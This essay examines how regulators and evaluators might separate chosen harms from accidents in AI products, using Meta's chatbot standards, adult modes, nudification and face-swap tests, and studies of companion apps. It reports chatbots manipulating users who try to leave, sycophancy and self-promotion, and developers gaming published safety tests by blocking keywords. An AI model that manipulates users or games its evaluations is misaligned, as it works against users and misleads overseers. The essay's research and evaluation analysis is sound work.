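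The content of the notice also matters. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to a letter about chatbots that he sent to Zuckerberg in September 2023. Such a general warning might lead a careful company to investigate, but it can't establish that the company knew what its bots were saying to children. The Wall Street Journal gave much more specific notice in April 2025, when it found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role play with users of all ages. Meta removed the passages from its standards about four months later.

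A rule based on notice could reward companies for not looking for problems. The Code's high-probability rule covers a developer who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, but a developer who never suspects it is still only negligent. Outsiders can reduce the advantage of not looking by sending the company dated examples that its engineers can reproduce, and keeping proof of delivery.

### Should oversight depend on intent?

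The argument that it should has five premises:

1. Evaluations, audits and incident reports work best when the developer wants to find harm and remove it.
2. A developer that has chosen a harm expects to lose something by revealing or removing it.
3. The usual tools will therefore miss more chosen harms than accidents, or will find them without changing the product.
4. Tools that don't need the developer's goodwill, such as compulsory inspections, are too costly or intrusive to use on every product.
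5. Regulators can identify the developers that have chosen a harm early enough to treat them differently.

If all five are true, regulators should look for signs of choice and reserve their more forceful tools for companies that show them.

It is plausible that developers have weak incentives to remove harms they chose, but they also have weak incentives to prevent accidents. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged that the people most responsible for addressing AI risks are not the people most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives. The experts also gave competition between developers an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities, partly because a race can lead companies to release unsafe systems. Both findings apply to accidents as much as to chosen harms. However, fixing an accident mainly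 takes engineering time, whereas to remove a chosen harm a company must also give up the revenue or users for which it accepted the harm.

It is more doubtful whether regulators can identify intent early enough. If they need a compulsory inspection to learn what a company intended, they can't use its intent to decide whether to inspect. They would have to start with what they can see from outside, such as how the company advertises the product, what its published rules allow and how it responds to warnings.

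There is also a moral argument for treating intentional harm differently. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, describes intentional torts as "aggressive interactions" whose harms are morally different from accidental ones. This distinction helps justify heavier penalties, including punitive damages, but has little bearing on how to test a model.

The opposing view is that rules should depend only on the harm done. Someone digitally undressed in a photograph is exposed whether or not the developer intended it, and gains nothing from an inquiry into the developer's state of mind. The law already has rules of this kind. The *Model Penal Code* recognises that legislatures may impose absolute liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for both negligence and strict product liability, and the latter does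 not require the family to prove carelessness. Harm-based rules spare victims from having to obtain internal emails, and do not reward companies for staying ignorant.

This view is persuasive about what victims are owed but less so about prevention, because the same harm can need different remedies. OpenAI withdrew its update once it understood the problem, so better information was enough. Meta's safety staff had already supplied information about the companion chatbots, but the company still adopted fewer restrictions than they recommended. A harm-based penalty could change such a decision only if it exceeded what the company earned from the feature. Identical penalties would also treat a company that promptly reports and repairs a mistake no better than one that conceals a decision.

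Regulators can use harm to decide whether a product has to change and whether victims receive compensation, and use evidence of intent to decide how closely to inspect the company and how severely to punish it. New Mexico's case against Meta over its social media platforms has elements of both. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law. The jury counted 37,500 violations on each of two claims, which came to $375 million at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to the legal news service MLex. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge still had to decide a separate nuisance claim. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026).

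### Proving what a company intended

Another objection is that a company has no single mind. An engineer may know that a feature harms people while the manager who approves its release does not. The *Model Penal Code* includes corporations in its definition of a person "where relevant", so a court can treat a company as the wrongdoer, but the code doesn't settle whose knowledge counts. Meta's messages illustrate this difficulty. Child safety staff objected to romantic chatbots, product leaders wanted fewer restrictions, and lawyers and policy staff approved the written standards.

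One answer is to ask what the people with authority to release or withdraw the product knew when they decided. Disagreement elsewhere in the company doesn't cancel their decision. Objections that reached them help prove that they knew of the danger.

Documents are the most direct proof, but they vary in value. Standards that several departments have approved come close to a statement of what the company intends. An email in which one employee repeats what other managers said about Zuckerberg's decision is much weaker, and Zuckerberg himself wrote none of the messages cited in the January filing. Relying on documents also puts companies at a disadvantage if they write down their rules and let staff object in writing, because they leave more evidence than companies that do neither.

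Jurors have nonetheless decided what a company knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In a federal trial in Oakland that summer, the states suing Meta produced a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. A former engineering director testified that Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety, as Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reported. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That trial therefore produced no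 verdict on what the company knew.

Evidence of a company's incentives proves little without evidence of what it knew. Common Dreams quotes a Reuters report, based on two people's accounts, that Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The report suggests why Meta might have accepted a risk. But most consumer technology companies want people to use their products more, and OpenAI also paid attention to whether users came back.

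A company's conduct after a warning is often easier to establish, because outsiders can date the warning and the response. OpenAI began to reverse its update three days after completing the release. Meta's staff were arguing about romantic chatbots and minors in early 2024, and the company removed the passages on children from its standards in August 2025. Later that year it blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and in January 2026 it withdrew teenagers' access to AI companions until it had a new version. A long delay can be innocent if, for example, a safeguard is difficult to build. That may explain the delay in some of Meta's later changes, but not in removing the passages from the standards, which the company did within weeks of Reuters' questions.

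## When a permissive mode is not a harm

Proof that a company intended a feature does not show that the feature harms anyone. Every permissive mode is deliberate, so if intent were enough to make a mode harmful, a setting that lets adults read erotic fiction would count the same as an app that makes fake nude images of strangers. Regulators and auditors therefore need a way to distinguish modes that injure someone from those that are only distasteful to people who don't use them.

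### Arguments for permissive modes

Supporters of permissive modes appeal to adult autonomy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) writes that OpenAI internally describes this principle as "Treat our adult users like adults", which he explains as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For example, he says ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should if an adult asks.

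His harder example concerns the cost of needless refusals. ChatGPT should not normally explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does so. A filter that reacts to the subject alone would stop the novelist along with the person in danger. Altman has also conceded that tighter rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. On the company's forum, a user who wanted an age-verified adult mode told OpenAI to "stop sterilizing art", in a post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*

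xAI made a similar case for artistic expression. In BetaNews' *Grok Imagine launches Spicy Mode, for 'edgier, more visually daring' creations*, a spokesperson said that the aim was "to empower creative freedom". On this view sex is a legitimate subject for art, and a filter that treats it as a hazard narrows what people can make.

Supporters also object to a few companies deciding matters of taste for everyone. When critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI applies the same reasoning to politics. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which introduced a new version of its rules for model behaviour, states that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model is causing significant harm.

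These arguments are strong where the only person affected is an adult who asked for the content. But the companies that make them stand to earn money from permissive modes. In August 2025 Altman said that some features would "juice growth" but conflict with OpenAI's long-term goals, and that he was proud the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar". He announced the erotica plan two months later. A company that loosens its rules also still sets standards of taste, because it decides what to keep refusing.

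### Musk's R-rated standard

In a post on 14 January 2026, Musk said that Grok may show upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, but not of real people, citing what R-rated films on Apple TV show (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). He called this the de facto standard in America and said that it would vary elsewhere with local law.

As a rule this is defensible, because it excludes both children and real people. But it describes what Grok was meant to do, and Grok's output over the previous two weeks had not followed it. The comparison with films is also imperfect, because actors in an R-rated film have agreed to appear and the studio finishes the film before the public sees it. An image generator makes a new picture for each request, sometimes from a stranger's photograph, so the rule works only if the software can tell real people from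 imaginary ones.

Altman also compared his plan to R-rated films, but he was talking about the audience, with protection for younger users and leeway for adults. Musk's comparison was about what a picture may show. A developer needs to decide both who can use a permissive mode and what it may show them.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI raised the idea publicly in May 2024, in the first version of its Model Spec. The rules barred the assistant from producing erotica or extreme gore, but OpenAI added in a comment that it was exploring whether it could offer such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported that the company would still not allow deepfakes.

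In October 2025 Altman promised to allow erotica for adults from December. Fortune (2025) reported that he later called it "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out. He also questioned whether the material was safe for young adults, since nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be.

December passed without a launch. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the mode again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons:

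- Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which engineers found hard to filter out.
- OpenAI's advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachment, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach".
- The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
- Some investors thought the likely revenue too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

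The 10% figure doesn't separate adults mistaken for minors, who would lose access, from minors mistaken for adults, who would gain it, so it can't show how many children would have got in. Altman had said OpenAI would treat doubtful cases as under 18, which should mean that more of the errors affect adults.

OpenAI said it would study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identified as under 18 into a version of ChatGPT without romantic language. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that adult mode still had no launch date in September and that the existing limits on erotica still applied.

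### What American law protects

The First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, limits what governments can ban. It doesn't require a company to offer all legal material, and such material can still do harm.

The leading case on wholly synthetic images is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court struck down part of a 1996 federal law. That part banned any image that appeared to show a minor in a sexually explicit act, even if no child had taken part. The Court had earlier allowed bans on images of real children because their circulation goes on harming the child and the trade in them pays for further abuse. In *Ashcroft*, it reasoned that virtual images record no crime and create "no victims by [their] production".

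As Mai and colleagues explain, the protection doesn't cover images that are obscene or that depict an actual, identifiable child. To decide whether a work is obscene, a court asks whether an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals to prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious artistic or other value. The answers depend on context, so a filter can't determine them from the image alone. *Ashcroft*'s reasoning supports protecting nude pictures of imaginary adults, but it doesn't extend to an altered photograph of a real woman, because that picture has a victim.

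Generative AI has also weakened the premise that making a synthetic image creates no victim. Some models were trained on real abuse images, and Mai and colleagues argue that this harms the survivors again. Courts still follow the precedent, however. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated CSAM that depicts no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The defendant was also charged with producing and distributing such images and sending them to a child, but the appeal concerned only possession, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge agreed that precedent required the result but wanted new guidance from the Supreme Court.

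The US Supreme Court settled much of the argument over age checks in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority held that adults have a right to see such material but "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important government interest and not burden speech substantially more than necessary. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, a much harder test, because the law impedes adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

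*Paxton* makes it easier for states to require age checks on adult AI services, but the Texas law may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, because erotica would probably make up far less of its output than the law's threshold of one third. The law also requires official identification or a check based on transaction records, whereas OpenAI planned mainly to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT.

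### Four tests for permission and harm

Four questions separate most acceptable modes from most harmful ones. Does the mode affect anyone who did not consent? Can the user consent to what it does? Is the user a child? Does the mode work against the user's interests?

Consent and age are separate questions because some adults can't consent either, such as a person in a psychotic episode, and because nobody can consent to a feature they don't know about. A permissive mode is a harm if its users are minors or haven't consented, but whether the developer chose that harm depends on what it knew.

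| Mode | Touches someone who did not consent? | Can the user consent? | Is the user a child? | Works against the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic fiction | Not if the characters are invented | Most adults can | Depends on the age check | Usually not |
| Nudification tool | Yes, when the photograph shows someone else | Only for pictures of themselves | An adult user does the same damage | Usually not |
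| Companion that pressures users to stay | Usually not | Not to pressure they don't know about | Depends on the age check | Yes |
| No political filter | Only if the output targets particular people | Most adults can | Matters less than for sexual content | Only if it steers them covertly |

Erotic fiction about invented adults harms no third party, whatever happens in the plot. A company may have good reasons to refuse the incest scenes that troubled OpenAI's engineers, but harm to a third party is not one of them. That changes if the user names a colleague in the story, and more so if he sends it to her.

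With a nudification tool, the user's consent is irrelevant because he can't consent for the woman in the photograph. A woman who edits a picture of herself harms nobody, but to allow only that use, a developer would have to verify that the user is the person pictured. Musk's standard avoids this problem by excluding all real people.

The romantic companion chatbot is a harder case because the person harmed is the customer. It can pass all four tests if an adult chooses it and understands what it is. But its developer might make it plead loneliness whenever the user tries to log off. She agreed to affection but not to pressure to stay online, which takes up her time for the company's benefit. Testers would need to distinguish such pressure from ordinary warmth, and the difference is hard to measure.

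A mode with no political filter will offend many people who never use it. If offence or political influence counted as touching a third party, the test would rule out most political speech, so the phrase has to cover something narrower, such as a false accusation against a named person. The user's own interests matter if the chatbot has a hidden slant, because a system prompt that quietly favours one party is incompatible with the user's autonomy in a way that answering any political question is not. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise combines openness to ideas with a rule against steering users to serve an agenda.

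### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

Removing a permissive mode can also hurt people. About half the users of Replika, a companion app made by Luka, describe their chatbot as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened the app's age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning. Chatbots that had joined in before now replied, "let's change the subject".

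*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February return to their old chatbots.

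*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) overstates the evidence when it presents the fivefold rise as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can damage mental health. De Freitas and colleagues say their Reddit data can't establish causation, and people who post about an app are probably more attached to it than most users. The size of the reaction still makes coincidence unlikely, since negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

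Their causal evidence comes from an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those told that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those told that nothing had changed. An option to restore the old version reduced the rating to 39. These were reactions to an imagined loss, but they suggest that a company can reduce the harm of a withdrawal without preventing all of it.

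Both sides of the argument over permissive modes can use this episode. Adults lost something they valued because of a problem with children's access, which supports the case for autonomy. But their distress also suggests that some of them had become dependent, which is what OpenAI's advisers feared. The practical lesson for developers is that timing matters. OpenAI shelved its adult mode before anyone had formed a relationship with it, so people were disappointed but didn't lose a companion.

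### Where the tests leave room for disagreement

Sexual images of imaginary children expose a gap in the tests. Read literally, the question about third parties allows such an image if no real child appears in it or in the model's training data, but that is not a good reason to conclude that the image is harmless. xAI's own rules forbid fictional depictions, and the law in England and Wales covers even cartoons. Mai and colleagues warn that models trained on abuse imagery normalise extreme violence, a harm to children in general that none of the four questions captures.

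Politicians rarely consent to satire, so a strict consent rule would forbid a good deal of legitimate comment on public figures. Most people would let a chatbot mock a minister's policies but not generate fake nude images of her. They may disagree about a realistic fake video of her saying something foolish, even if it is labelled as fake.

People can also accept all four tests and still disagree about how many mistakes an age check should be allowed to make. A stricter check keeps out more children, but it turns away more adults or requires them to hand over identification, which Altman called a privacy compromise.

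The hardest disagreement is over who should judge a user's interests. An adult may prefer a chatbot's company to other people's and resent being told that this is bad for her. A developer that overrules her is paternalistic, but one that accepts her preference may be relying on an attachment its own product created. Evidence that users of a feature sleep less or see fewer friends would help, especially if they also said they wanted to stop. Without such evidence, a developer can reasonably offer the feature to adults who ask for it, as long as it doesn't penalise them for leaving.

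## Evaluations when the harmful output is what was specified

A safety test or audit that uses the developer's own rules will pass any harmful output those rules allow. Many tests still rely on a developer's policy, either from the company being tested or from another company.

### From prompts to a violation rate

In a standard safety test, testers write prompts, send them to the system and record the responses. A grader (a person or another AI model) labels each response as acceptable or as a violation. The violation rate is the share of responses labeled as violations.

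EditSafetyBench is a test of this kind for tools that edit pictures on instruction. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as a request to improve the image quality, three asked the tool to hide sensitive content, and three asked it to do something harmful. They sent the 5,940 pairs to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and graded each system only on whether it returned an edited picture. They did not check whether the edited picture was harmful.

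Gemini blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions and GPT Image blocked 81.6%. But when an unsafe image came with a neutral instruction, Gemini blocked only 24.2% and GPT Image only 22.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanisms respond mainly to the text of a request and much less to the image.

The benchmark's 11 risk categories, which include violence, sexual content and deception, come from OpenAI's content policy, and Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation software to pick the clearest examples of safe and unsafe images. This approach is reasonable for studying whether companies block what they say they prohibit. It is less useful for studying nudification, because none of the categories is defined by whether the person pictured consented. The benchmark would count an ordinary photograph of a clothed colleague as safe, even though someone could use it to make a fake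 nude of her.

Evaluating a model against a different company's policy can change the result without measuring harm any better. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the definitions used in 17 safety classification schemes. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard, counts any response containing erotica as a violation. xAI's published instructions for Grok placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults. The same erotic story about adults would therefore fail under Llama Guard and pass under xAI's instructions, and neither result would show whether the story had hurt anyone.

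### The same outputs under two standards

Two standards can diverge widely. Suppose a company sells an image editor whose rules prohibit full nudity of real people and, to avoid controversy, any picture that mocks a politician. Independent researchers instead count a picture as a violation if it sexualises an identifiable adult without consent. The company and the researchers grade the same 500 outputs.

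| Outputs (all figures invented) | Number | Company's rules | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits and refusals | 300 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Real adults in transparent underwear, without consent | 100 | Allowed | Violation |
| Real adults fully nude, without consent | 20 | Violation | Violation |
| Explicit pictures of invented adults | 60 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Non-sexual satire of politicians | 20 | Violation | Allowed |
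| **Violations** | **500 outputs** | **40 (8%)** | **120 (24%)** |

Sampling error can't explain the gap, since both rates describe the same pictures. If the company then blocks everything its own rules prohibit, its rate falls from 8% to zero, and it could truthfully announce that it had eliminated every violation. The outside rate falls only from 24% to 20%, because the company's rules allow the 100 pictures of people in transparent underwear.

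Investigators should also look for chosen harm in those 100 pictures, which the company's rules allow but the outside standard prohibits. The 20 nude pictures of real people broke the company's rules, so they look like safeguard failures. Investigators would still need evidence that the company knew about the 100 pictures, but they would know to ask about the decision to allow them.

The choice of prompts affects both rates. If the testers had sent fewer requests for transparent underwear, the outside rate would have been lower, so a rate means little unless the testers publish the kinds of prompts behind it. They should also name the standard they used, because outside standards differ. Mai and colleagues note that creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence in England and Wales, whereas US federal law punishes distributing one but not creating it.

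Developers can object that an outside standard imposes someone else's taste. This objection is strong against a standard that prohibits all erotica, but much weaker against one based on consent. Publishing both rates lets readers judge for themselves.

### Face-swap apps

In the largest published test of this kind on mobile apps, *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) used a standard they set themselves. They studied face-swap apps, which put the face from one picture onto the body in another. They found 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap", and tested the 155 that worked and let the user supply both pictures.

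The researchers tried to use each app to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, repeating this with four pairs of pictures showing a man and a woman with lighter and darker skin. All the people were AI-generated, so the test created no intimate images of real people. An app that accepts a generated face would presumably accept a classmate's, because it cannot check who consented. The researchers used the apps as any customer would, without tricks to get past filters. When an app returned a vague error, they tried again with clothed pictures, and if that worked, they counted the error as a successful block.

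Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed all four swaps, 16 completed some of them, and 30 blocked all four, so 125 apps (81%) produced at least one nude picture. On Apple's store, 80% of the apps completed every swap, compared with 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference, because Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block restricted content and Apple has no specific rule of that kind.

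None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, and most of the apps' terms of service didn't specifically prohibit it. A tester who checked only whether the apps enforced their own rules would often have had no rule to check. The neutral search term also makes the 70% figure more informative about face-swap apps in general. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found the apps for *Broken Promises* partly by searching for words such as "nudify" and "undress". That method shows what is available to someone who wants to undress a person in an image, but not how common the ability is among ordinary apps.

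We can't tell from the 70% how many of these developers chose the harm. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use and that neither the developers nor the two stores were taking the necessary precautions. That describes neglect at least as well as a decision. The 16 inconsistent apps look more like accidents, since they evidently had some kind of filter. Eight of them failed only on one picture of a darker-skinned person, which suggests that the filter was poorly trained or tested.

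Other details suggest that some developers knew their apps could be used this way. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit material but completed the swap anyway. The researchers also looked at 50 apps that they had excluded from the main test because the developer, not the user, supplied the bodies. None offered nude bodies, but 22 offered sexually suggestive ones that the developers had selected, under labels such as "hot girls" and "bikini".

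### Testing every version of the product

When testers look for accidents, they can reasonably start with the default version of a product, because the developer wants every version to be safe. But a developer that permits a harm may do so only in one mode, for paying customers or through one access route. In January 2026, for example, xAI's limits on undressing real people were stricter on X than in Grok's own app. Testers should therefore list every combination of mode, subscription tier and access route that the public can use, and report a separate rate for each. They should use ordinary accounts, because a company that recognises its testers could show them a stricter version.

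Skipping paid subscriptions to save money can distort an evaluation's results. Daffalla and colleagues had to pay to reach the face-swap feature in 61 of the 109 apps that completed every swap, but in only 9 of the 30 that blocked them all. If they had tested only free features, they would have missed more than half of the worst apps. Unlocking one of those apps cost $5.47 on average.

Alibaba's online Qwen service blocked 12% of neutral edits to unsafe images, while a downloaded copy of the model behind it blocked nothing in 5,940 attempts. A good result for a hosted product is therefore weak evidence of what people can do with the same model at home, and home use accounts for much of the abuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on one 4chan board over 41 days. More than 42%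 of the images came from the Stable Diffusion family and about two thirds of the videos came from Wan, both downloadable.

Evidence from reported incidents also favours testing products over testing models alone. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or put them at risk. The harms occurred alongside misuse, poor governance or unsuitable deployment more often than alongside defects in the model. This finding is provisional because the people classifying the incidents agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong. It also depends on which incidents reach the news.

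To measure the effect of a permissive mode, testers should send the same prompts from otherwise identical accounts with the mode on and then off. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 30% of requests to undress a real person succeed with the mode on and 5% with it off. The mode, which the developer controls, then accounts for 25 percentage points. If 30% succeed either way, the mode isn't the cause, and blaming it would leave the problem in place. This may have been true of Grok, since users on X did not need spicy mode to undress people. Testers should also report pictures of invented adults separately from pictures of real people.

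After a developer announces a fix, testers should repeat the test with the old prompts and with new wordings of them. In EditSafetyBench, GPT Image blocked every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although OpenAI's own moderation software rated the two instructions as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. A developer that blocks the words in a published test can pass a retest with the old prompts while users still get the harmful output by using synonyms.

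The retest also needs to include harmless requests, because a tool that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to obscure the sensitive parts of unsafe images, it blocked about a fifth of the requests, even though those edits would have reduced the harm.

If testers find no violations in a retest of 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would produce about 6,000 harmful pictures daily. To rule out a rare output on a very large service, testers need far more prompts or access to the company's own records.

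### Capability, propensity, specialisation and uplift

Some new laws ban image generators according to the purpose behind them, whereas a violation rate measures what a product does. Mai and colleagues, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, examine what measurements can contribute when a tool's legality depends on its purpose. They discuss four measurements, and developers with very different intentions can get similar scores on all of them.

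The face-swap study measured capability, which is whether a system can produce a given kind of output at all. Capability is weak evidence of purpose, because the operations involved are common and mostly innocent. Software that fills in a missing part of a picture can repair a torn photograph or replace someone's clothes, and general-purpose models can produce explicit images although nobody built them for that.

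Propensity is how readily a system produces such material compared with other content. A generator that returns nude pictures when the user asks for a day at the beach has a higher propensity than one that returns them only on explicit request. High propensity might result from a developer's decision or from training data the developer never examined. Researchers have adapted methods from psychological testing to measure propensities in language models, and Mai and colleagues say these methods still need to be adapted for image generators.

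Specialisation is the extent to which someone has adapted a system for a particular output. People often do this with a small add-on file, called a LoRA, that teaches a general model to depict one person or one kind of scene. They can train one on a home computer with a few pictures. Researchers can detect some specialised add-ons without generating any pictures, by feeding random noise through the model and examining its internal activity. Specialisation is the closest of the four to purpose, since adapting a model takes deliberate work. But whoever adapted the model may have no connection with its original developer. Someone can also combine a general editing model with an add-on trained on innocent photographs of one woman, in which case neither part is specialised for abuse. Mai and colleagues leave open how much specialisation would establish intent.

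Uplift is how much a tool helps people produce the material beyond what they could already do. It depends on the user: an experienced 4chan user who runs Stable Diffusion at home gains little from a face-swap app, while a teenager with a phone and no technical knowledge gains a lot. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial in which only one group receives the tool, but here the participants' task would itself be a crime. Uplift is also an effect on users, which can be large even if the developer didn't want it.

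Evidence of intent has to come largely from outside the test. Mai and colleagues mention how a tool was advertised, where it circulated, and the prompts and file names found with it. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* reports that some face-swap apps look harmless on Apple's store while advertising non-consensual intimate images on platforms outside Apple's control. In an output test, such an app could score the same as one whose developer was merely careless.

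Tests can still provide dated notice of a harmful behaviour, which helps to establish what the developer knew. A second test a month later can show whether the developer left the behaviour in place.

### Manipulation as a product feature

Researchers have also tested for designs that work against the user, which are harder to grade than nudification because each message can look harmless. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely person to stay online may never write anything on a list of prohibited content. Of the 144 categories that Egal and Taskin could classify in the schemes they examined, 104 describe properties of the model's output and only 15 concern the user's condition or the effect on the user.

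*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own intentions, often for profit. The researchers wrote 660 prompts intended to provoke six such patterns and sent them to 14 models from five companies. Three AI models graded the 9,240 responses. On average, 48% showed the pattern that the prompt was designed to provoke. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 77% for "user retention", which includes encouraging a false sense of friendship. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still usable.

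The prompts were adversarial, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users met these responses. It also doesn't show that the companies wanted them. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Their evidence is that models promoted their own makers at very different rates, from 1% of the relevant prompts for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. A company could produce that result by training its model to advertise, but a model might also have learned flattering descriptions of its maker from the internet. The system prompts of the finished chatbots might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they were private, so Kran and colleagues couldn't test their effect systematically.

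*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) came closer to normal use. It examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. Manipulation included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, ignoring the farewell, or pretending to restrain them physically.

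| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. To test whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. People who received a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6.

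Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and about three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence that the replies work against what users want at that moment. It provides little evidence about long-term dependence, because each person had a single conversation with a chatbot that was new to them.

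It is less clear whether the companies chose this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues regard it as the apps' default because it appeared after only four exchanges, and they take the result for Flourish as evidence that design intent matters. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, while the other companies earn more when people stay longer. But a comparison with one app can't show that motive explains the difference. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive companion may reflect its author's taste, and a model can learn clinging farewells from romantic fiction without anyone asking for them. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them. A company that knows how often its own app does this and changes nothing would have difficulty calling the behaviour unavoidable.

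### When the test itself would be a crime

A tester who asks an image generator for CSAM and receives it has taken part in making an illegal image, whatever the reason for asking. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, the government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution for these images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The same law restricts developers who want to test their own products. Lord Hanson wrote on the government's behalf that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify whether their interventions work (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

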